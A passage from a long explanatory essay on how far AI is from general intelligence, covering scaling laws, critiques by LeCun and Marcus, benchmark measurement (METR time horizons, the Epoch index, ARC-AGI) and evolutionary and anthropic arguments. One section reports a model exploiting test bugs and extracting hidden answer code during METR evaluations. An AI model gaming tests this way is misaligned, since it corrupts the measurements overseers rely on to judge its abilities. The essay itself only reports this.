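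Insiders' comments are no easier to interpret. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus contrasts two statements by OpenAI's chief executive. In the first, Altman said that "we now know how to build AGI as it's usually understood". Fourteen months later, he bet that researchers would find a new architecture that improved on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. Marcus takes this as an admission that AGI needs a breakthrough. The words he quotes don't show that, because Altman may think that a better architecture exists and that the present one would get there anyway.

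### What scaling laws predict

The strongest evidence that AI has become an engineering problem is that developers can predict some of the results of their spending. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its size and data. A common form is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is its number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data were, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. Researchers find A, B and the two exponents by fitting the curve to smaller models. They then use it to predict how a much larger model will do before they pay for it.

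Suppose both exponents are 0.3, which is close to published estimates for language models. To halve the two terms that can shrink, developers need about ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. Training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by text, so it rises roughly a hundredfold. Halving the terms again takes another factor of a hundred, bringing compute to about 10,000 times its original level. Progress is steady on this measure, but each step takes far more compute than the last.

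This is a partial version of what Levin and Maas call a production function, the relation between resources and results. We can't use it to estimate how far away AGI is, because nobody knows which value of L, if any, corresponds to AGI. Lawson's formula, by contrast, specifies a target. A developer with a perfect scaling law could calculate how well next year's model will predict text without knowing whether it could run a business.

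Part of the difficulty is that L averages over all kinds of text. A model can improve the average by learning more names and dates or by learning to follow a proof, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. The formula also covers only one kind of training. Developers now also improve their models by rewarding them for good answers and by letting them work on a problem for longer, and those methods need their own scaling laws. Like any fitted curve, a scaling law may also fail outside the range researchers have tested.

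The formula also assumes that developers can find the text. In *will scaling work*, an imaginary debate between a believer and a sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum, the sceptic claims that developers would need 100,000 times more data than they have. They can reuse text, add pictures and improve their algorithms, but the sceptic regards these as one-off gains that can't keep up with exponentially growing demand. The believer answers, in effect, that anyone whose main objection is a lack of data has nearly conceded that the method works.

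The believer has a point, but a method that needs 100,000 times more text than people have written isn't practical, so developers would have to get data some other way. They can for some subjects, because a computer can run a program or check a formal proof, and a model can then learn from its own attempts. A legal strategy or a novel is much harder to check automatically.

### What may be missing

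In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says one problem with language models is that they learn by predicting every detail. This works for text, because a model can give a probability to each of a limited number of possible next words. It doesn't work for video, where the number of possible next frames is astronomically large and most of the detail is unpredictable.

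Scientists avoid this problem by ignoring most of the detail. To predict the pressure of a gas, a physicist needs its temperature, its volume and the amount of gas, but not the position of every molecule. LeCun wants AI systems to find such simplified descriptions for themselves and make predictions in those terms. His design for this is called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture).

He also thinks that an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. With a good world model, a system can simulate many sequences of actions and choose one that reaches the goal, as a person can when planning a route across an unfamiliar city. A pure language model writes one word after another and doesn't search for the best answer.

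LeCun's criticism is of pure language models, so it fits the chatbots of a few years ago better than today's systems. He accepts that some newer systems produce many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. He considers this a primitive kind of search and no longer counts these systems as pure language models. He would still say that they should search among simplified descriptions of the world instead of among words.

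His remaining complaint is about training. Developers pay experts to write good answers to common questions, but uncommon questions are endless, and a system that seemed brilliant can suddenly fail at something basic. He concludes that AI needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" and that reaching human-level intelligence is "still a scientific question". He has a financial interest in being right, because his company, AMI Labs, is trying to make those breakthroughs. Amodei has one too, because his company is betting on the current approach.

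Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who did much to show what scaling could do, has also shifted his emphasis from scaling to research. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He still told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected systems that learn like people within five to twenty years.

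Transformer, a news site about AI, uses driving to illustrate the gap in learning between people and AI. Its writer needed 50 hours of supervised practice to get a licence in Florida, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had over 130,000 times as much practice on real roads. The comparison is a little unfair, because the learner had already spent years seeing, moving about and riding in cars, and because Waymo has to keep improving long after a teenager would have passed the test. But these differences don't explain a gap this large.

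Language models also lack continual learning. Developers normally fix a model's parameters when training ends, so the model doesn't learn permanently from its work.

Whether AGI needs these abilities depends partly on its definition, since Chollet's requires efficient learning and OpenAI's doesn't. People also disagree about whether current methods can produce AGI under either definition. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

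Researchers have also misjudged such questions before. In *Toward the Starting Line*, Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017) argued that AGI research hadn't really begun. They thought the gap between existing methods and AGI was too large for ordinary AI research to close until someone made a big conceptual leap. They pointed out that AGI was a niche subject and that most AI researchers didn't claim their systems understood anything the way humans do.

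That same year, researchers at Google introduced the transformer. It may have been the leap Alpcan and colleagues were waiting for, or ordinary research may have got much further than they thought it could. One of their complaints still holds, because nobody has a mathematical account of creativity or flexibility. But experts in 2017 couldn't tell how close they were to systems that would write programs and hold conversations, and today's experts may be no better at judging how far off the next advance is.

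Engineers can sometimes make progress without a theory. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines more than a century before Sadi Carnot explained what limits their efficiency. Their builders could improve them by trial and error because they could see that a better engine used less coal. AI developers are in a similar position when they can measure what they want.

### Would a breakthrough take long?

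The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI could still arrive soon even if LeCun is right that language models aren't enough. He reasons from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Transformers have been the leading approach for nine years, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine more. Modern deep learning, the broader method of training networks with many layers, is 16 years old by his count, so he expects an advance as big as that in about 16 more.

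A simple version of the law gives the chance that an approach of age a will last at least another t years as

a / (a + t).

The formula gives one half when t equals a and three quarters when t is a third of a, so there is a 25% chance of a successor to the transformer within three years and of a successor to deep learning within about five. Alexander emphasises these times because they are about as short as those forecast by people who think language models are enough. The formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for a successor to the transformer and more than 48 years for a successor to deep learning.

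The estimate also assumes that AGI needs only one breakthrough, while LeCun says it needs "a few". If it needs two independent advances as big as the transformer, and researchers look for both at the same time, the chance of having both within nine years is one half times one half, or 25%. If it needs three, the chance is about 12%. Alexander expects faster progress than the law suggests, because far more people now work on AI and AI itself will help them. But the law is only a rough guide, and his argument works best for showing that people who say a new paradigm must be decades away can't be sure of that.

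He adds that laboratories won't put much effort into new paradigms while the old one keeps working. If scaling stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the ideas they already have, and then he expects progress to resume.

Fusion gives some reason to doubt this. When tokamak progress stalled in 1995, physicists had plenty of other designs to try, but those started behind the tokamak, and some still only match the tokamaks of the early 1970s. A new kind of AI could probably run on the same chips and learn from much of the same data, though, whereas a new kind of fusion machine can reuse little of an old one. Alexander notes that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, which they wouldn't have to repeat. His "few months" is still a guess, because it assumes somebody has already had the right idea.

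In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander argues more simply that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human intelligence. At a common-sense level, this answers Pinker's claim that intelligence isn't the kind of thing that can keep increasing. But a series can keep increasing without passing a particular level. The numbers 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on rise for ever without reaching 1. Alexander may well be right that AI won't level off below the human level, but he needs evidence about how AI improves, beyond the fact that it has improved so far.

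### How the work differs from fusion research

Even if AGI needs as many new ideas as the sceptics think, researchers can test ideas about AI much faster than ideas about fusion. ITER's builders will have waited decades to burn deuterium and tritium. An AI researcher can train a small model in hours or days, and even the largest training runs take months. At one experiment a week, a researcher can run about 500 in ten years, and thousands of researchers can work in parallel.

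Small experiments can mislead, however. LeCun says that it can take five to thirty years to show that an idea works, and that deep learning was one of the slow ones. A student with a good idea may be unable to test it on a large amount of data without a company's help. An idea that works only at great scale will look like a failure in small experiments, and the laboratories that could afford a proper test may be busy improving their existing products. Anything that has to learn by moving about in the physical world is slower still, because a robot can't make a million attempts in an afternoon without a good simulation.

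A trained AI model is also cheaper to copy than a fusion reactor. If ITER works, a second ITER will still need its own magnets, vacuum vessel and building, but a trained model is a file. Running many copies takes a lot of computing power, but nobody has to train the model again, and when Waymo's engineers improve its driving software they can install it in every car. This affects how hard the problem is, because AGI would have to be built only once, whereas fusion power has to work in one machine after another, at a price that electricity companies will pay.

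The largest practical difference between AI and fusion may be that partial success in AI earns money. NIF has released four times as much energy as its lasers delivered, but nobody can sell that energy. A fusion company has to persuade investors to fund every step until it has a working power plant, while an AI company can sell systems that are nowhere near general. LeCun recalls that within 18 months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition, practically every phone that could recognise speech was using it. Image recognition spread as quickly, and cars soon used it for automatic emergency braking.

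So AI research is less likely than tokamak research was to stall just short of its goal for lack of money. But sales also influence what researchers work on. LeCun complains that industry research is too narrow. Alexander disagrees with him about nearly everything else here, but also expects companies to avoid risky new ideas as long as scaling is profitable. If the missing science is in an unprofitable area, the money could even delay its discovery.

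AI systems already do some AI research, whereas a half-built fusion reactor can't help to design the other half. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, summarises the debate over how much this matters. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. Outsiders can't easily check this, because METR relied on unpublished data and on the company's own measure of capability. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of progress in AI costs more than the one before, and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. Both could be right, if AI is doing more of the research while each advance takes more research than the last.

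## Do benchmarks measure the distance that remains?

METR's evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up is mostly benchmark scores. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

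The rate of progress doesn't tell us how far there is to go. Fusion researchers can compare a machine's triple product with the value they calculated in advance for ignition, but AI researchers have no such value for AGI. They have several good ways to rank models, and people often read these as measures of the remaining distance. Three of the best known are METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the ARC-AGI tests.

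### Task length

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Its tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For the majority, METR pays people to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

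where t is the time a person needs and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours. Those two figures fit a curve with a b of 1. If the same curve held for short tasks, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more short tasks to measure one.

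METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tries to correct several misreadings of the time horizon. The horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long an AI can work unattended, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also assumes a person who is new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task.

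Marcus argues in *The latest AI scaling graph* that human time is the wrong measure of difficulty. He is right about some jobs, such as assembling bookshelves, where twenty take twice as long as ten but are no harder. METR excludes such jobs by counting only tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces. At least within software, longer tasks do tend to be harder for AI, or the curve wouldn't fit.

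In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with a larger set of tasks. The best horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. These rates depend somewhat on the choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Under the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed.

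The human times are uncertain too. METR measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would shift the date at which the trend reaches a given length by only 1.2 doubling times, because it wouldn't change the trend's slope. But if METR's testers were better at the harder tasks, the slope itself could be wrong, and ErnestScribbler couldn't check that without more data.

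### Above 16 hours

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and it is running out of tasks that models fail. Only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

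OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating. METR (2026) found that it exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives three estimates of the model's horizon: 11.3 hours if METR counts the cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counts the cheating as success, and 71 hours if it discards those attempts. The last estimate has an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the top of which is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

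By September, METR (2026) was using five tasks to assess Claude Opus 5.5. One was a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, says the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

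The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving here too, from "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for the newest models. But nobody can extrapolate a trend from two verbal grades, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

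### An index without a finish line

The research group Epoch AI deals with saturated benchmarks by joining many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses the method that Ho and colleagues set out in their Rosetta Stone paper, which assumes that each model has a single capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model at 140 would score 12%, a model at 150 would score 50%, and a model at 170 would score 98%. A model at 190 would score 99.97%, too close to the score of the model at 170 to reliably tell them apart on this benchmark. Epoch can still separate the two with a harder benchmark if enough models have taken both benchmarks to show how much harder the second one is.

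Cosmologists extend their distance ladder in much the same way, with each method calibrating the next. But their ladder starts from geometry, which gives distances in metres, whereas Epoch had to choose its units. It did so by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. By Epoch's figures, GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, and the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year. Nobody knows whether AGI is at 170 or 300. Chess ratings have an arbitrary zero too, but a chess program's rating could be compared with Kasparov's, and there is no ECI score for a "general human" to compare with a model's.

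Lacking an ability that none of the benchmarks test also doesn't lower a model's score on the index. Anthropic's version has this problem. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that this version measures tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

### Tests that run out

François Chollet began the ARC-AGI series in 2019 to test how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The best models now score about 98% on these puzzles. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games, all of which people can solve. The games have no instructions, so a player has to discover both the goal and how to reach it.

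When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The same model scored 99.9% that day with another harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model. The foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other models, but the higher score means that software outside the model could fairly easily supply much of what it lacked.

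Unlike the ECI, ARC-AGI-3 has a human score to aim for, but reaching that score isn't the same as reaching AGI. Chollet has suggested that we will know that AGI has arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That is a sensible test of arrival, but it doesn't measure how far away AGI is, because nobody knows how many more such tasks people will think of.

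FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50. Epoch, which runs the benchmark, later found errors in many FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that set in September 2026 and then solved the last problem unsolved by any AI. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the problems changed, but the corrections can't account for a rise from about 5% to nearly 100% in 14 months.

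New benchmarks soon bring the scores back down. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test that covers fields such as chip design, law and biology. The best model scores 12% on it. People who design a benchmark for the best models choose tasks that those models mostly fail, so a low first score reflects the choice of tasks rather than how much of the distance AI has covered.

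### Solved tests and unfinished work

A test usually captures only part of what its designers care about. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models had passed the human score on a reading comprehension test, yet were useless for most purposes. METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists some of the differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom tight, and few tasks punish a single mistake.

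OpenAI and Google have published figures on how well their AI agents do real research work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026, without human help, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing software to run finished models. From these and similar data, Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about 9 minutes. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's horizons are 33 and 41 times as long.

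Naam also argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. But between March and October, success rates doubled for two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled for four-to-eight-hour ones. OpenAI's data are therefore much stronger evidence that performance on real work lags behind the benchmarks than that the gap is growing.

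Developers can also tune a system to a test, on purpose or by accident. Sarma and colleagues report evidence that material from widely used benchmarks has appeared in training data, so a model may have seen the answers. Even without such leaks, training by reward works best on answers that a computer can check, and benchmark designers prefer such answers too. Models are therefore likely to improve faster on benchmarks than on work that a computer can't score.

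People sometimes change the goal after a machine reaches it, which is known as the AI effect. Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler described it by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Some of the sceptics whom Chen and colleagues criticise probably define intelligence this way.

But there can be good reasons to change a goal. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares AI to the computer graphics of the 1980s and 1990s. Each year's films looked astonishingly real until the next year's showed what had been missing, such as hair that moved properly. It was fair for audiences to expect more, because they had learned what realism required. The essay admits that it can't say exactly what current AI lacks, but is sure that something is missing because there is so much AI still can't do. We can check a claim like that by asking whether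 a system that passed a test can do the job the test was supposed to represent. The reading program of 2018 couldn't, so it was reasonable to ask for more. If a system can do the job and people still ask for more, Tesler's rule is the better explanation.

### Did people overestimate the difficulty?

If AI systems keep passing tests years before people expect, general AI may be easier to build than people think. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a March 2026 post by a METR staff member, gives this view some support. Its author had expected slower progress that year, but by February agents were writing web browsers and compilers, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested.

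Progress has also been faster than METR's own long-run trend. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about two hours in April 2025. At one doubling every 196 days, the best model a year later should have had a horizon of about seven hours, but Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16.

These mistakes all underestimate the speed of progress, so forecasters should probably expect AI to solve the next checkable task sooner than seems likely. The same reasoning applies less clearly to AGI, because the surprises come mainly from mathematics and programming, where developers can train on automatic rewards. Research judgement seems to have improved more slowly. Anyone who thinks it will soon follow needs an argument that progress on checkable tasks carries over to research judgement, and the results at METR and OpenAI suggest that so far this progress carries over only in part.

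### A month or a year?

Many people extend METR's trend to guess when AI will be able to do long projects. Suppose that the 50% horizon was 16 hours at the beginning of April 2026. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000, so the horizon would have to double

log₂(167/16) = 3.4 times

for tasks of a month, and 7.0 times for tasks of a year. At 89 days per doubling, month-long tasks are ten months away from that starting point. At 196 days, they are 22 months away.

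Someone who wants to rely on the system might require 80% success instead of 50%. With b equal to 1, that divides the horizon by four, which adds two doublings. If the tasks must be real research work, Naam's factor of 33 adds another five.

| Finish line | Doublings needed | Date at 89 days each | Date at 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long benchmark tasks, 50% success | 3.4 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
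| Year-long benchmark tasks, 50% success | 7.0 | December 2027 | December 2029 |
| Year-long benchmark tasks, 80% success | 9.0 | June 2028 | January 2031 |
| Year-long real research tasks, 80% success | 14.0 | August 2029 | October 2033 |

Switching between the fast and slow trends moves the date by one to four years, depending on the finish line. The choice of finish line moves it by about two and a half years on the fast trend and nearly six on the slow one. People often argue about whether progress is accelerating, but even if they agreed, their forecasts could differ by years because they have different tasks in mind. None of these finish lines is AGI, since a system that could finish year-long software projects might be unable to run a school.

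The table also assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last. Some people expect later doublings to come faster, because anyone who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one. Second Thoughts doubts this, because with two months available it can make sense to spend a couple of weeks comparing several designs or learning a new technique, which are additional skills. Training may also get slower, since a model that learns only whether it succeeded gets one bit of information from a month-long attempt.

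Measurement will get slower as tasks get longer. If METR wanted three people to attempt each of twenty year-long tasks, it would have to pay for 60 years of work. It could estimate the times instead, as it already does for most of its long tasks, but then the scale would depend on guesses for the task lengths that matter most to forecasters.

### When two benchmarks disagree

Two benchmarks can disagree by far more than the two values for the Hubble constant, and unlike those values, both can be right. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time horizon to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model can therefore have a horizon of ten hours in one field and one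 minute in another.

Because of this, AI researchers lack a check that cosmologists rely on. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. The old and new confidence intervals overlapped, so chance could explain some of the difference. But METR also thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which means it is now estimating a slightly different quantity, so someone who suspected an error in the old estimate couldn't confirm it from the new one.

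Agreement between benchmarks is hard to interpret too. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, in line with METR's recent trends. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested, and both measures depend heavily on tasks that a computer can check. If checkable tasks overstate progress, both measures are wrong in the same direction, as local measurements of the Hubble constant would be if the geometric distances they share were wrong.

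The ECI and OpenAI's internal records give two estimates of how long a research task an agent should be able to finish four times out of five, and these estimates differ by a factor of 33. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools, so those problems are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Predictions of how agents would do at OpenAI would have been badly wrong if they were based on the benchmarks, even if every benchmark score was correct.

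## Can the brain, evolution or complexity theory put a limit on the difficulty?

Since benchmarks don't show how far away AGI is, some researchers have tried to put limits on its difficulty without them. Those who start from the human brain or its evolution mostly hope to find an upper limit. Others use complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation a problem requires, to argue for a lower limit. None of these approaches has produced both a useful lower limit and a useful upper limit.

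Brains prove that general intelligence is physically possible, as stars prove that fusion is. The brain is the more helpful proof because it also shows that general intelligence can fit into a small space and run on very little power. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, whereas stars depend on their enormous size to sustain fusion.

But this only shows what a finished brain needs to run, not how much work it takes to find a design. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible before people managed it, and Moravec thought that natural examples of intelligence should make us confident of matching them "in short order". The comparison partly weakens his argument, because people watched birds for thousands of years before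 anyone built an aeroplane. If brains work by ordinary physical processes, AGI is possible, but it could still take almost any finite amount of work.

### Blind evolution and clever engineers

A more ambitious argument is that evolution produced people without foresight and without having intelligence as a goal, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce something similar before too long. Shulman and Bostrom examine two versions.

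One version of the evolutionary argument treats evolution's success as a sign that the problem can't be extremely hard. This assumes that engineers can solve any problem that evolution can solve without great luck, which itself needs evidence. Someone who was already optimistic enough about AI researchers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument.

The other version is more concrete. Engineers could run evolution on a computer by testing a population of programs, copying the best ones with random changes, and repeating. To estimate how powerful a computer they would need, Shulman and Bostrom count neurons. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, they would have 10²⁴ in total, and other animals might bring this to 10²⁵. To replay a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life. A simulated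 neuron takes between 1 and 10¹⁰ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. At the most detailed level, the computer would have to perform

10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁴⁴

operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom put the lower end of the range at 10³¹, although the inputs they list multiply to 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years, so another century at that rate would multiply their speed by about 10¹⁵.

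Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. They wouldn't have to repeat the long contest between parasites and immune systems, and they could set tests that reward intelligence alone. Shulman and Bostrom say this might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. So the computing power required could be anywhere from 10⁹ operations per second, which a phone can exceed, to 10³⁹, which would be out of reach even after a century of steady improvement. If the programs also need realistic bodies and surroundings to learn from, simulating those would take more computation.

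### Was the Earth lucky?

Both versions assume that intelligence wasn't especially hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom contrast this with what they call Hard Intelligence, in which only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produces a species like ours. Even then, any species that asked how hard intelligence is to evolve would live on a planet where it had evolved, so we can't infer how likely intelligence was to evolve just from the fact that it did so here.

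If the Earth was that lucky, a computer that replayed its history would almost certainly not produce intelligent life. Engineers would have to simulate enormous numbers of planets, and even 10⁴⁴ operations per second would be far too slow.

How much we can learn from our own existence depends on a question about probability that philosophers haven't settled. Suppose God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people, and you discover that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

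Under the self-sampling assumption, you treat yourself as a random member of whatever group exists. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Everyone has a low number if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people do if it landed tails. Learning that your number is low therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, which gives heads a probability of 100/101, or about 99%.

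Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you know your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. The low room number then favours heads by the same factor, so the probability of heads is 50%.

The two assumptions also lead to different conclusions about evolution. If we apply self-sampling to all intelligent species, our existence isn't evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because every such species finds that evolution succeeded on its planet, whether success is common or rare. Under self-indication, we should favour by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because it implies that many more planets have observers like us.

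No realistic amount of biological evidence could outweigh a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Some people will see this as a reason to reject self-indication, since it yields a confident conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. Under the same rule, anyone who gives any initial credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain of it.

### Octopuses and locks

People who prefer self-sampling have to look at the biological evidence. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved at least once among our own ancestors, but not that it evolved anywhere else. Shulman and Bostrom therefore give weight to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since developed large nervous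 systems, good memories and the use of tools. The crow line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

This suggests that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to get from a primitive nervous system to a crow, but luck could have mattered elsewhere. Slides by Shulman, published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), list three possibilities: human-level intelligence may also evolve easily, there may be a hard step between animals like crows and people, or the wormlike ancestor may have had an unusually good kind of brain to build on. Nervous systems like that ancestor's evolved only once, so we can't check the last possibility by looking at other lineages. A crow's brain might also be a dead end, like a chess program that plays very well but can't learn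 anything else.

The timing of evolution gives another clue. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where we hear only from those who succeed. One lock might normally take ten hours and another a million years. Among the successes, both locks open after about the same time on average, because both had to open within the hour. We therefore can't tell from the times how hard the hardest locks were, but we can learn something about how many were hard. If there were a great many hard locks, the last one would nearly always open just before time ran out.

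Under this model, the chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ. By the estimates that Shulman and Bostrom use, the Earth can support life for about 5.5 billion years, and people appeared with 1.1 billion years left, after 80% of the time had passed. If there were seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish this early would be

0.8⁷ = 0.21,

or 21%. For 100 hard steps it would be about two in ten billion. So intelligence probably didn't require dozens of very unlikely steps in a row, and at most one is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

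The physicist Brandon Carter used similar facts to reach a gloomier conclusion. There is no obvious reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a habitable planet. If the typical time were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, so most planets never produce intelligence.

Even if he is right, AI may not be hard, because the unlikely step could have been the first living cell, which engineers don't have to reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence perhaps moderately supports the view that intelligence wasn't exceedingly hard to evolve. This seems reasonable, but the evidence doesn't rule out a single step of almost unlimited difficulty in the evolution of early nervous systems, which engineers might have to repeat.

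### Cotra's biological anchors

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 when human-level AI would arrive. Her draft report estimates how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020. A model is transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition depends on a model's effects rather than its abilities, so transformative AI isn't quite the same as AGI.

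Cotra based her estimates on several quantities from biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report gives these medians and weights:

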